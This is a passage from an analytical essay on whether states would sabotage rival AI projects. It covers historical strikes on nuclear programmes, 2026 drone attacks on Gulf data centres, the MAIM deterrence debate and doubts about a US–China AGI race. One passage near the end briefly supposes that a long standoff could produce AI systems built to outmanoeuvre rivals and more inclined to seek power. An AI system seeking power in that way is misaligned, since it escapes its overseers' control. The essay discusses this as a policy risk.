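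| The same, but the remaining route takes twice as much work | 18 | 2 | 9 |

The attack in the third row brings the bomb 18 months closer, even though it destroys most of the work. In the last row, the harder route offsets the extra effort. Osirak probably belongs between these two rows, but nobody can say exactly where, because we do not know how hard Iraq would have tried if Israel had not attacked the reactor.

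The end of Iraq's programme also shows why secrecy matters. American aircraft bombed many nuclear sites in the 1991 Gulf War, but they missed some because the United States did not know where they were or that they existed. United Nations inspectors found and dismantled much of the rest after the war, but only because Iraq had lost and had to let them in.

### The stolen bomb

The Soviet Union chose to steal American atomic bomb technology rather than try to destroy it. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist on the British team at the Los Alamos laboratory, gave Soviet intelligence a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb in 1945. Theodore Hall, a young American physicist, separately passed on information about the same design. Having two sources helped the Soviets check that neither was feeding them false information.

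After Hiroshima, Stalin reportedly told his scientists that the bomb had upset the balance of power, and he ordered a crash programme. The first Soviet bomb, tested on 29 August 1949, was nearly a copy of the American one. Historians commonly estimate that spying saved the Soviet programme one or two years.

Spies could not supply a nuclear industry, so Soviet workers had to mine uranium, build reactors and extract plutonium. Soviet physicists also repeated many of the stolen calculations and measurements because the security chief, Lavrenti Beria, did not trust the spies. The American Alsos mission had removed most of the uranium ore it found in Germany, but a Soviet team found more than 100 tons of uranium that the mission had missed. Igor Kurchatov, the Soviet programme's scientific leader, thought this uranium saved about a year.

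The Soviets soon stopped depending on theft. Their scientists were already working on a better bomb, about half as heavy and twice as powerful, which they tested in 1951.

The test took Washington by surprise. Three weeks later, CIA analysts who had not yet heard about it still reported 1953 as the most likely date for a Soviet bomb. The Baruch Plan, an American proposal for international control of atomic energy, had already failed. In January 1950 President Truman ordered work on the hydrogen bomb to go ahead, and Fuchs confessed the same month. The United States tested its first large hydrogen device in 1952, and the Soviet Union had a comparable bomb by 1955.

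Soviet spies' theft of American nuclear secrets restored the balance of power sooner but brought neither side much security. Some prominent Americans called for a preventive attack on the Soviet Union, but their government rejected the idea. The two countries then spent decades in a nuclear arms race. The spies are not to blame for all of this, because the Soviet Union would almost certainly have built a bomb in the early 1950s without them.

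### How often do states attack?

These cases are famous partly because they are dramatic, so they may not be typical. Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps compiled a more complete record of the times since 1941 when a state attacked another's nuclear facilities or seriously considered it. Their later work on whether such attacks succeed covers 16 attacks between 1942 and 2007, most of them during wars already under way. As of 2012, they counted only two peacetime strikes, Israel's raids on Osirak and, in 2007, on a Syrian reactor.

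*Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, the study that introduced the data, finds that an attack, or serious thought of one, is more likely under three conditions:

- The two states have fought each other before.
- The state building the programme is highly autocratic.
- The two states have very different interests in foreign policy.

The link with past fighting is strong. In Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010), the estimated effect was 2.8 times its standard error. If there were no link, a result that large would arise by chance about once in 200 times. Other researchers later reran the code on the same data and got the same figure, which confirms the arithmetic but not the choice of cases. There were so few attacks that a handful of decisions about what to count could affect the result.

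Governments have often planned an attack and then dropped it. Fuhrmann's survey, written before 2013, describes six pairs of opponents in which one side attacked the other's programme before it had a bomb, counting the Allies against Germany as one pair. It describes seven more in which a state considered an attack and held back. The true number is probably higher, since a plan that comes to nothing is easier to keep secret than an air raid. The obstacles are fairly clear in four of the seven:

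| State considering an attack | Target | Period | What stood in the way |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | China | Early 1960s | The military costs, and no Soviet help |
| Soviet Union | South Africa | 1970s | Washington did not agree to help |
| India | Pakistan | 1982 to 1987 | Fear of international condemnation, among other reasons |
| United States | North Korea | 1994 | The risk of a major war, and then a diplomatic deal |

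The other three were Egypt against Israel in 1967, Pakistan against India in 1984 and South Korea against North Korea in 1991. India came especially close to attacking when Prime Minister Indira Gandhi approved a strike on Pakistan's enrichment plant, then called it off at the last minute.

It is still unclear what holds governments back from attacking. An early version of the study by Fuhrmann and Kreps (2009) found little evidence that fear of retaliation or condemnation deters them. States accepted serious consequences if they felt threatened enough. Yet such fears clearly influenced Washington's decisions about China and North Korea, and India's about Pakistan. Perhaps they are decisive in individual cases, but the sample is too small to show a statistical pattern. Leaders can also overestimate the danger of condemnation. President George W. Bush refused an Israeli request to bomb the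 Syrian reactor because he expected a severe backlash. Israel then bombed it alone, and few leaders objected.

Fuhrmann and Kreps think peacetime attacks delayed the target's nuclear programme, but only modestly. Wartime attacks did less because aircraft missed or planners did not know where to aim. The most useful strikes came early, when the target had few sites and was still far from a bomb, but at that stage the danger is hardest to prove and an attack is hardest to justify.

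In 2012 Fuhrmann and Kreps thought an attack on Iran's nuclear sites was less likely than news reports suggested, partly because Iran had never fought a direct war with Israel or the United States. Israel and Iran began striking each other's territory in 2024, and in June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear programme. The timing fits the finding about past violence, though two pairs of opponents are not much evidence.

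Iran hoped that being close to a bomb would protect it. *What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability?* (2026) describes how its officials began openly threatening to build nuclear weapons if their enemies crossed certain lines. This seemed to work at first. But as Iran's other defences weakened during 2024, its leaders came to see the nuclear programme as something they had to protect and became quieter about it. The programme eventually attracted the attack it was supposed to deter. A government that boasts of being months away from superintelligence could similarly frighten its rivals before it has anything that would protect it.

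*Reinforcing the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (Horschig, 2024) counts assassination, sabotage and hacking as well as bombing, and identifies 70 attacks on nuclear programmes since 1942. Assassination was the most common method, followed by air strikes. Seven of the attacks came in the two years after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, more than in any earlier two-year period. This wider count fits the expectation that governments will prefer attacks that demand little of them and that they can deny.

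### The attacks on data centres in 2026

Until 2026, hackers carried out most attacks on data centres. Before dawn on 1 March that year, during the war between Iran and the United States, Iranian drones hit two sites in the United Arab Emirates belonging to Amazon's cloud-computing arm, Amazon Web Services (AWS). Responsible Statecraft's *Why Gulf data centers became deliberate targets in Iran War* (2026) reports that the strikes started fires and knocked out banking apps across the region. Drones also damaged AWS facilities in Bahrain.

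Amazon reported structural damage, power loss and water damage from firefighting. Iran attacked the company's Bahrain site again on 21 July. By early August, Iran and the United States had struck at least five data centres in the Gulf region, including an Iranian site hit by the United States, according to *AI data centers have become sitting ducks in the Iran war* (2026), a CNN story in Egypt Independent. The story dates the first Bahrain attack to 30 April, but Amazon's statements say the disruption there began in March.

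On 15 September, 198 days after the first strikes, Amazon announced that it could not restore its Bahrain facilities or one of its three UAE zones (Haranas, 2026, *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*). A zone is a group of data centres with its own power and connections. Some customers permanently lost data, according to *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain* (Markovic, 2026). Amazon was working on replacements but gave no date for reopening.

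| | Bahrain | United Arab Emirates |
|---|---|---|
| First damage | March 2026 | 1 March 2026 |
| Later attack | 21 July | None reported by early August |
| State in mid-September | Whole region offline | One of three zones beyond recovery, and repairs continuing elsewhere |

Iran's strikes on Amazon's data centres were wartime attacks on an adversary's infrastructure, not attempts to stop an AI system that Iran feared. Iran said it attacked Amazon for supporting the American military, with which Amazon has large contracts. Anthropic's Claude, which runs on AWS, reportedly helped American forces assess intelligence and identify targets in the war. Even if that influenced Iran, it would have been attacking a tool its enemy was already using rather than preventing a future superintelligence. The strikes show that data centres are vulnerable and that states will bomb them in a war, but not whether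 a state would start a war to stop a rival's AI.

A data centre is a large warehouse full of expensive equipment, and Philip Wray, who runs the property business of the insurer MSIG USA, told CNN that little can be done to harden one against bombs and drones. The UAE has considered putting future data centres underground, according to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*. *Why Data Centers Have Become Military Targets* (Hall, 2026) also reports attacks on data centres in Russia and Ukraine, which may add to the precedent.

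But the work done in a building can continue after the building is disabled. Most of Amazon's customers in the region resumed operations elsewhere by restoring backups or copying data they could still reach. An AI company could do the same if it had enough spare computing power. Training a leading model takes a very large number of chips, and one of Amazon's business partners told Haranas that computing capacity is already scarce. Losing a small site might therefore delay an AI company by days, while losing its largest might delay it by many months.

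### How AI differs from the nuclear cases

Sinking the Norwegian ferry worked because Germany had no other large supply of heavy water. An AI model's weights are a file, and its owner can keep copies in several cities, so an attacker who destroys every chip in one data centre may leave the model intact. To set a project back for long, the attacker would have to find and destroy the copies too, corrupt them without anyone noticing, or destroy more chips than the owner could replace.

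Because AI models can be copied, they are harder than nuclear weapons to destroy for good and quicker to use once stolen. After Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a bomb design, its engineers still needed four years to produce the plutonium and build the bomb. Stolen model weights are already a finished product, so a state that had suitable chips could be running the model within days. The victim would have much less time to respond than the United States had in the 1940s.

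Governments ran most of the nuclear programmes in these cases, whereas private companies build the leading American AI systems and sell access to them. A single data centre may serve banks, hospitals and armies, so an attack on it would harm many people with no part in the rivalry, including customers in neutral countries. Companies also choose where to build and how much to spend on security. Amazon's commercial investment in Gulf sites put an American company's property within range of Iranian drones.

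The most important difference is that the United States and China both have nuclear weapons. The original study by Fuhrmann and Kreps covers only targets without nuclear weapons, so its finding that retaliation does little to deter attackers may not apply to either country. Fuhrmann's survey contains only one attack on the nuclear facilities of a state that already had the bomb. In that attack, Iraq fired missiles at Israel's Dimona reactor during the 1991 Gulf War, and they landed far from it. The closest parallels to a strike on American or Chinese AI are the proposals to attack the Soviet Union in the 1950s and China in 1969, neither of which was carried out.

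Covert attacks are another matter. Horschig's list includes cyberattacks in 2022 on American national laboratories, which belong to a nuclear power.

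## Would a threat to sabotage rival AI projects stop a race or speed it up?

If hackers can attack a nuclear power's laboratories without starting a war, governments might use the threat of such attacks to keep each other from building superintelligence. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) calls this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. Under MAIM, a state tempted to seek AI dominance would hold back because it would expect its rivals to sabotage the project before it succeeded.

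### How would MAIM work?

If a state races to build superintelligence alone, it threatens its rivals whether it keeps control of the system or loses it, so they have reason to stop the project. They may also be able to, because a leading model needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware in data centres that are hard to put underground because they are so large and hot, and most AI companies have weak security.

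Hendrycks and colleagues therefore say that MAIM describes the situation the leading AI powers are already in. They also want governments to manage it deliberately, so that nobody blunders into a war by acting on a vague suspicion.

The possible responses to a rival's AI project range from spying to covert sabotage, open cyberattacks, physical attacks on data centres and finally wider hostilities that might have little to do with AI. A state can start with the mildest and escalate only if its rival presses on, which gives the rival several chances to back down.

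The plan depends on several conditions to keep the standoff stable:

- Governments tell each other which AI projects they would not tolerate and how they would respond.
- They build data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people.
- They learn to tell dangerous projects from ordinary AI services, so that nobody attacks a data centre for running chatbots.
- They let rivals see some of their work, for example through inspections, so that spies are not the only source of information.
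- They avoid hardening their AI projects so much that rivals could no longer interfere with them.

Asking a state to leave its most valuable technology exposed is unusual, but a rival that can stop a project by hacking it has less reason to bomb it. Hendrycks and colleagues expect the standoff to last only until states can replace it with something they can verify.

### How does it differ from nuclear deterrence?

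The name recalls mutual assured destruction (MAD), in which each nuclear power can destroy the other even after suffering an attack itself. The two arrangements differ at almost every step:

| | Nuclear deterrence | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| What each side threatens | The rival's cities and armed forces | The rival's AI project, and other targets if milder steps fail |
| What triggers the response | A nuclear attack | A project that might lead to superintelligence |
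| Who can see the trigger | Both sides, usually within minutes | The developer, and perhaps the rival's spies |
| What survives an attack | Enough weapons to retaliate | Probably the researchers, their methods and copies of the model |
| How the threat works | It punishes the attacker afterwards | It stops the project before it succeeds |

Deterrence by punishment persuades a state that it would regret an action, while deterrence by denial persuades it that the action would fail. The lower rungs of the MAIM ladder rely on denial, and the highest relies on punishment. David Abecassis explains in *Refining MAIM* (2025) that denial is usually more stable, but may not be enough unless failure is almost guaranteed. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which published the work, has long warned about superintelligence.

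Mazarr objects in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that MAIM reverses the logic of nuclear deterrence. It would make peace depend on both sides always being ready to launch a successful first strike, whereas nuclear peace rested on neither side being able to launch one.

The plan's defenders accept the difference but deny that it is a flaw. In AI Frontiers in September 2025, Hendrycks and Adam Khoja, a colleague at the Center for AI Safety, replied to earlier critics. They compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme, and argue that a state that expects sabotage has reason to hold back even if it would never learn who was responsible. They call such sabotage preemptive, although most of it would be preventive.

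*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) uses a mathematical model to show why fear of disaster restrains nuclear powers but might not restrain states racing to AGI. In a nuclear standoff, a first strike is worthwhile only if victory is worth more than:

*V* = (*I* + (1 − *π*)*D*)/*π*

Here *π* is the chance that the strike disarms the enemy, *D* is the damage from retaliation if it does not, and *I* is the loss from making the attempt itself. If *π* is 0.5 and *I* is 1, raising *D* from 10 to 100 raises the threshold from 12 to 102, so a more destructive war is easier to deter. *D* drops out of the model of the AGI race because a state that waits is no safer from an AI disaster, since its rival may go ahead and cause the same one. MAIM would add a loss that a state could avoid by not racing, and the model has no such loss.

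*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) describes an older proposal that would use threats to protect AI projects rather than to stop them. In 2022, Baum and colleagues suggested that rival AI powers could coexist fairly peacefully if each threatened to retaliate for attacks on its essential AI infrastructure. This is closer to nuclear deterrence than MAIM is, but it would protect reckless projects as well as careful ones.

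### Could a rival tell when to act?

A deterrent needs a line that both sides understand, and the threatening state must be able to tell when its rival crosses it. MIRI considers this the weakest part of MAIM.

The line that Hendrycks proposes is an "intelligence recursion", in which a huge fleet of AIs designs the next generation of AI without human help. It is a sensible choice because this is the likeliest way for a small lead to become a large one. But Arnold (2025), in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, gives four reasons why a rival might not see it:

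- Spies can track chips and data centres, but progress may come from better algorithms. DeepSeek's R1 model surprised senior American officials in January 2025 partly because the company had needed so much less computing than its American competitors.
- A breakthrough may come faster than spies can report it and leaders can respond.
- The work may be spread across many laboratories and sites.
- Spying to check a rival's progress looks much like spying to steal its methods, so the monitoring could itself provoke a crisis.

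If its information is poor, Washington might, for example, see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud-computing service, mistake this for a bid for superintelligence and attack. It might also miss a real bid. Arnold describes a danger much like Schelling's reciprocal fear of surprise attack, set off by the mere suspicion of a breakthrough.

Even the developers would find it hard to tell where the line is. MIRI points out that developers often cannot predict what their next model can do. A model that is better at programming will probably also be better at AI research, so there may be no separate activity to forbid. People could also withdraw from the work so gradually that nobody could say when the recursion began.

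Hendrycks and colleagues hope that the threat of sabotage will give states enough leverage to demand inspections. MIRI calls this circular, because a state needs the information from inspections to know when to carry out the threat. A state could avoid this problem by threatening something else, such as ordinary data centres or targets unrelated to AI, but that would be blackmail on a much larger scale.

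Hendrycks and Khoja answer that in most projections a recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave plenty of time to act. They also think a vague line can still work. American generals have said that they might use nuclear weapons in response to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure, and nobody has tried to find out how destructive it would have to be. If talking failed, the rival would learn from the first mild acts of sabotage that it had gone too far.

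The comparison with infrastructure is weaker than it looks. If a cyberattack blacked out the eastern United States, everyone would know that something terrible had happened, and the only doubt would be about the response. With AI, governments may disagree about whether anything has happened. Covert sabotage is also a poor way to send a message, because engineers might blame a failed training run on a bug or on the wrong country. Hendrycks and Khoja may be right that anonymous sabotage can discourage a project, but it cannot also warn the victim unless the victim can work out who was responsible and why they did it.

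MIRI would draw the line much earlier, at the production of advanced chips or the concentration of large amounts of computing power. Outsiders could monitor those more easily, and states would have more time to recover from a mistake. But states would have to delay some useful AI along with the dangerous kind. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that better transparency could support earlier lines too, so part of the dispute is about how much useful AI to give up for a line that everyone can see.

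### Would sabotage stop a project or only delay it?

Sabotage may delay an AI project without stopping it, because a developer can return to an earlier saved copy if a training run goes wrong, or continue with its remaining equipment if some is lost. MIRI gives the example of Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges but probably affected only about 11% of those it could have. In the AI crisis exercises that Abecassis has seen, the American and Chinese players often sabotaged each other's projects but never halted AI development. A few games are weak evidence, but they are consistent with the history of attacks on nuclear programmes, which have usually delayed the work rather than ended it.

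Sabotage may also become less effective. Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) that better algorithms and chips will eventually let developers advance without enormous data centres. Attacks on data centres do little to prevent those improvements, so MAIM could slow AI but probably not stop it for good.

Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr, three analysts at RAND, raised a further problem in 2025. A state loses its AI project whether it gives the project up or its rivals sabotage it. If the two losses are about equal, the state might as well race and hope its rivals fail to stop it.

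Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful even if it does not prevent superintelligence. A threat aimed at the riskiest kinds of research would make safer kinds more attractive. A state that raced anyway would have to spend heavily on protection, leaving less for research. If it refused to negotiate and hardened its data centres despite repeated warnings, its rivals would have "ample confirmation" of its belligerent intentions.

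But frightened states harden their data centres too. Burdette and Demelash recommend such protection as a way to avoid war, and so does *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026). If Washington took their advice, a Chinese government that reasoned like Hendrycks and Khoja could mistakenly conclude that the United States was preparing a bid for dominance. Jervis's spiral model centres on this kind of mistake.

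Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, sketch an alternative to MAIM in which the United States promises massive retaliation for sabotage, hardens its AI projects and deliberately makes its progress difficult for rivals to see. They call this risky, but not obviously riskier than MAIM without clear lines. If both sides adopted this strategy, each would know less about the other and have fewer mild ways to interfere.

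Protection against hackers could make missile strikes more likely. *Against racing to AGI* describes a future in which companies use so many AIs to repair their software that cyberattacks no longer work. A state that still wanted to stop its rival could then only attack physically, and it might fire on a data centre because it wrongly believed that the most advanced system was inside.

Delaney notes that supporters of MAIM might therefore advise the United States not to aim for the highest level of computer security. Lower security would keep cyberattacks available as an alternative to bombs, but it would also make the models easier for foreign spies to steal. In a comment under Wildeford and Delaney's article, one defender of MAIM treats such theft as a form of maiming because it narrows the gap between rivals.

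### Would the threat itself lead to war?

The RAND critics called the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja say this mistakes self-defence for aggression, because the coercive act is the attempt to dominate everyone else. They add that most of the dangers the critics describe, including bad intelligence, sudden breakthroughs and premature attacks, come from the race to superintelligence and would exist without MAIM.

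Dropping the doctrine would not remove the temptation to attack, but having one can make governments more willing to act on it. Officials would prepare targets, train people to hit them and expect their rivals to do the same. The RAND critics feared a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in which each side would study the other's laboratories so intensely that it would often see threats that were not there.

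Mazarr also doubts that the threat is believable. Neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets on the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. A smaller attack might be possible, but the attacker would risk war for a result that might not last. Rendall and colleagues, writing in October 2026, still consider it unclear whether cyberattacks would work.

The saboteur also has to worry about retaliation. The American nuclear policy of 2018 left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack, so Wildeford and Delaney argue that China might not dare to sabotage an American project. Hendrycks and Khoja use a very similar American threat to argue that vague red lines can deter. It is hard to use both arguments in support of MAIM. If vague threats really have protected the American power grid, they might also protect American data centres,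 and then Washington would have little reason to stop racing.

Some American advice would strengthen that protection. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), an agenda published in July, calls the lack of a clear policy for deterring attacks on American AI a significant gap. It recommends committing to specific responses, such as sanctions, if another state steals a model or attacks AI infrastructure. Officials would keep a detailed plan mostly secret and publish a shorter, vaguer version for rivals.

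CNAS wants officials to rehearse intervening against a Chinese AGI project. A government can consistently want to protect its own projects and be able to stop a rival's, but if it achieved both, it would be free to race while its rival was not. MAIM requires both sides to be vulnerable, and neither has an obvious reason to accept that.

### Which claims divide the two sides?

Delaney separates the prediction that MAIM will happen from the recommendation that states should try to make it happen. The prediction rests on three claims, each assuming the ones before it. Delaney takes the United States as the leader and China as the saboteur, though the roles could be reversed or Russia could replace China.

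| Claim | Delaney's estimate | A reason to believe it | A reason to doubt it |
|---|---|---|---|
| China expects to lose nearly all its power if only the United States has superintelligence | 70% | An intelligence explosion could turn a small lead into dominance | Nuclear weapons might still protect China |
| China's attacks delay American AI by at least six months | 60% | China cannot trust American promises | China may fear a war, or expect to catch up |
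| The United States backs down | 60% | Americans care more about avoiding nuclear war than about dominance | Leaders may think China is bluffing, or refuse to look weak |

Multiplying the estimates gives about a 25% chance that MAIM will accurately describe events. The figures are one researcher's judgement, and the claims affect each other in ways that are hard to estimate. For example, China is less likely to attack if it expects the United States to hit back, and the United States is less likely to race openly if it expects China to attack.

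Critics disagree with different parts of the argument. Mazarr mainly rejects the first claim, arguing that superintelligence will probably arrive through many small steps and advance faster in some fields than in others, so no single moment would bring dominance. Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, treats MAIM as an example of the hype about AI and deterrence. MIRI takes the danger of superintelligence at least as seriously as MAIM's proponents do, but doubts that sabotage could prevent it. Wildeford and Delaney question both the danger and the remedy. Hendrycks and Khoja are more confident about the whole argument, and expect Chinese analysts to see the stakes as clearly as American ones do.

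MAIM already describes the world only in the weak sense that rivals could interfere with today's AI projects. In April 2025 MIRI asked why, apart from export controls, states were not already threatening or sabotaging each other to stop AI progress. In a later essay, Mazarr saw no sign that either Washington or Beijing was thinking this way. Hendrycks and Khoja themselves say that most leading AI companies are planning for an intelligence recursion. Perhaps states will act once one begins, but so far the prospect of sabotage has not led those companies to change their plans.

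A state might succeed in sabotaging its rival's AI project but start a nuclear war, or it might force both sides into a long, negotiated slowdown. Delaney compares these outcomes with one in which China does nothing and the United States reaches superintelligence alone. The best outcome depends on how bad a nuclear war would be, how likely researchers are to learn to control superintelligence with and without extra time, and how much one minds sharing the future with China.

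### When does the threat reward speed and secrecy?

A simple calculation can show when the threat would work. Let *V* be what a state gains by finishing first, *C* what it loses if its rivals stop it, and *s* the chance that they stop it in time. Compared with holding back, racing is worthwhile when:

(1 − *s*)*V* > *sC*

The rivals can therefore deter a race only if *s* is greater than *V*/(*V* + *C*). Suppose the prize is worth 10. If the racer would lose only its project, worth 1, the rivals need a 91% chance of stopping it. If they also threaten punishment that raises its loss to 10, any chance above 50% is enough. A harsher threat can therefore deter a race with a lower chance of success, but it is more likely to lead to war.

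The racer can also change *s* by moving faster or hiding. Suppose rivals have a fixed chance of finding and stopping the project in each month of its dangerous stage.

| Length of the dangerous stage | Chance of being stopped, at 10% a month | Chance of being stopped, at 5% a month |
|---|---|---|
| 24 months | 92% | 71% |
| 12 months | 72% | 46% |
| 6 months | 47% | 26% |

A state that needs two years to finish and cannot hide its project will probably hold back even if the threat is mild. If it can finish in six months, even the harsh threat is not enough to stop it. Good secrecy, which here halves the monthly risk, helps the racer about as much as finishing in half the time. The same threat can therefore discourage a state with a slow, visible project and push one with a faster project to hurry. If a finished superintelligence could block any further attack, as Mazarr and the other RAND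 critics expected, a state has more reason to hurry, because finishing would also protect it from sabotage.

False alarms weaken the threat too. Suppose *V* and *C* are both 10 and the rivals have a 60% chance of stopping a racer. Racing is then worth 4 − 6 = −2, compared with 0 for holding back, so the state holds back. But if nervous rivals have a 30% chance of attacking it anyway, holding back is worth −3 and racing becomes the better choice. Inspections could help by showing that a state really is holding back.

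The calculation leaves out what the rival is doing with its own AI. Delaney expects that the United States would probably escalate if China sabotaged American projects while racing ahead with its own, but would have more reason to accept a slowdown if China limited its own AI as well. A state that cannot compete in AI has less to offer in return, and Hendrycks and Khoja worry that a country such as Russia might prefer war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their models.

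In late 2026, the most advanced models still depend on large data centres, which makes them easier to sabotage. Better algorithms and stronger defences are likely to make sabotage harder. MAIM may therefore work best early on, when governments are least convinced that there is anything worth stopping. Fuhrmann and Kreps found the same problem with strikes on nuclear programmes.

*Against racing to AGI* suggests that even a temporary delay would give researchers more time to make AI safe and governments more time to reach an agreement. But it also warns that a long standoff might encourage states to build AI systems designed to outmanoeuvre their rivals, which could make those systems more inclined to seek power. Hendrycks and Khoja expect the pressure of mutual sabotage to lead states towards inspections, since wary rivals would not accept limits they could not enforce. That could happen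 if both governments wanted an agreement. If they instead spent the standoff hiding and hardening their projects, they would return to the race knowing less about each other and with fewer ways to interfere short of bombing.

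## Is the rival really racing, or does fear make it seem so?

Threats of sabotage, like most other responses to a feared AI project, are based on the assumption that the rival is trying to win a race. If the rival is not racing, those responses may give it a reason to start. The United States made this kind of mistake about Soviet missiles in the late 1950s, and declassified intelligence estimates show how large the mistake was.

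### The missile gap

The Soviet Union tested its first intercontinental ballistic missile in August 1957 and launched the Sputnik satellite two months later. Many Americans concluded that the Soviets would soon have far more long-range missiles than the United States, and called the expected shortfall the missile gap.

| Date of the estimate | What US intelligence agencies thought the Soviet Union had or could have |
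|---|---|
| August 1958 | 100 ICBMs in 1960 and 500 in 1961 or 1962 |
| June 1961 | 50 to 100 launchers |
| September 1961 | 10 to 25 launchers |
| *Actual number in 1961* | *About four* |

The early American estimates of Soviet missile numbers mostly reflected what Soviet factories could produce, because analysts did not know what the Soviet government had decided to produce. The first Soviet ICBM was enormous and slow to fuel, so the Soviets deployed only a handful and waited for a better one. American spy planes had photographed only part of the country, and the flights stopped after the Soviets shot one down in May 1960. In 1961, satellite photographs showed that the United States was ahead.

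Several groups gained from the overestimate of Soviet missiles. The US Air Force, which would operate most of the new American missiles, gave the highest figures. In June 1961 its intelligence staff believed there were about 120 Soviet launchers, while the Army and Navy thought there were only a few. Missile manufacturers won orders, and John F. Kennedy used the supposed missile gap against the Republicans in the 1960 election. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, also gained for a while by boasting that his factories turned out missiles like sausages. Many Americans who raised the alarm probably believed it, but they had little reason to look for evidence against it.

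Kennedy's government sped up work on new missiles, and by 1967 the United States had 1,054 ICBMs and 656 missiles on submarines. Defense Secretary Robert McNamara admitted that year that the country would not have needed so many if it had known more about Soviet plans. But ignorance explains only part of the build-up, which continued for years after satellites had shown that the missile gap did not exist.

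The Soviet Union put missiles in Cuba in 1962, partly to make up for its weakness, and then built large numbers of ICBMs. By 1972 it had about 1,600, roughly 50% more than the United States. The Soviet lead that Americans had imagined in 1960 was now real, at least in land-based missiles. The Soviets might have built many of these missiles anyway, but the American build-up gave them a strong reason to. The earlier fear of a German bomb did not lead Germany to build one, because Germany lost the war before it could respond.

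### Why the mistake is hard to notice

Once both sides are building, a government that started a race by mistake will see plenty of what looks like evidence that it was right. Suppose the United States thinks China is equally likely to be determined to race or to race mainly in response to what the United States does. A determined China would build a huge AI programme regardless. A reactive China would have a 20% chance of building one if the United States held back, and a 95% chance if the United States raced.

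| What America did first | Chance that China was always determined to race, once a huge programme appears |
|---|---|
| Held back | 83% |
| Raced | 51% |

If America has already raced, it can learn almost nothing about China's original aims from a huge Chinese programme. But officials who are sure that their own programme is defensive may forget that it could have frightened China. They would then interpret China's programme as if America had held back, and become 83% sure about China's aims when they should still be only 50% sure. Jervis found that officials in many spirals overlooked the fear they had caused.

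The best evidence about a rival's aims is therefore what it did before it had much to react to, or what it does today that a determined racer would not do.

### Who says that there is a race?

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge University, thinks the United States is repeating the mistake of the missile gap in a different form. In a passage that Rendall and colleagues quote, he says that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". In a longer extract in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), he argues that the race to AGI is mostly between American companies.

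Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, written by one of Ó hÉigeartaigh's co-authors, traces how the story spread. In 2017 Sam Altman reportedly told American intelligence officials that China had launched a Manhattan Project for AGI, and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One official later concluded it was a sales pitch. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg warned senators that restricting American work on technology such as facial recognition would let Chinese companies get ahead. In 2024 opponents of a Californian bill that would have required safety tests for powerful models said it would help China take the lead. OpenAI's advice on President Trump's AI plan mentioned China more than 30 times, including in support of looser copyright rules.

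Defence companies also benefited. The Pentagon's request for AI funding rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. Palantir and Scale AI, which both warned about China, won large military contracts during this period.

A motive to exaggerate does not make a claim false, and companies have financial interests on more than one side of the debate over export controls. Nvidia, which wants to sell chips to China, calls the controls misguided, while Anthropic, which competes with Chinese AI companies, wants strict ones. Some of the people who shaped the Biden administration's controls had worked on the risks of advanced AI and had no obvious product to sell. Paul Triolo, in The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, describes how a general worry about the misuse of AI turned in 2021 and 2022 into a worry about China reaching AGI first. We need evidence about China to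 judge whether that worry is justified.

### Is China trying to build superintelligence?

Ó hÉigeartaigh and the researcher Kristy Loke argued in The Wire China in 2025 that China was not racing to AGI. Most of the government's influential advisers doubted that AGI was close, and there was no sign of a huge state project to build it. Beijing mainly wanted companies to use AI to raise productivity, so that the economy would depend less on cheap exports. American Affairs likewise says that perhaps the most influential view in China is that AI is a general-purpose technology, much like electricity.

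Matthew Johnson of the Jamestown Foundation, an American research group, reads Chinese policy very differently. In *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy* (2025), he argues that using AI widely and building AGI are two parts of one plan. The Beijing city government and the science ministry backed an institute for general AI in 2020. In April 2025, Shanghai launched a programme covering several routes to AGI, and Xi Jinping told the Politburo to "seize the decisive opportunity and win the advantage" in AI.

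The two sides even disagree about the AI+ plan of August 2025, which set national targets for the use of AI. Johnson says it made AGI a long-term national goal, while Transformer says it never mentions AGI. Both can be right about the text, because Johnson infers the goal from passages about AI agents and large models. The Chinese term for AGI can also mean "general-purpose AI", so an official who uses it might mean a system that rivals human minds or one that is useful in many industries.

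In its latest Five-Year Plan, published in March 2026, China refers to AGI by name and promises to "explore development paths" for it. This is stronger evidence of official interest than Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke had in 2025, but exploring falls far short of a crash programme. In a report for CNAS, Stokes considers four interpretations of Chinese policy and concludes that the truth is a messy mixture of them all. AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing, but it is not the "North Star" that it is in Silicon Valley and may never become one.

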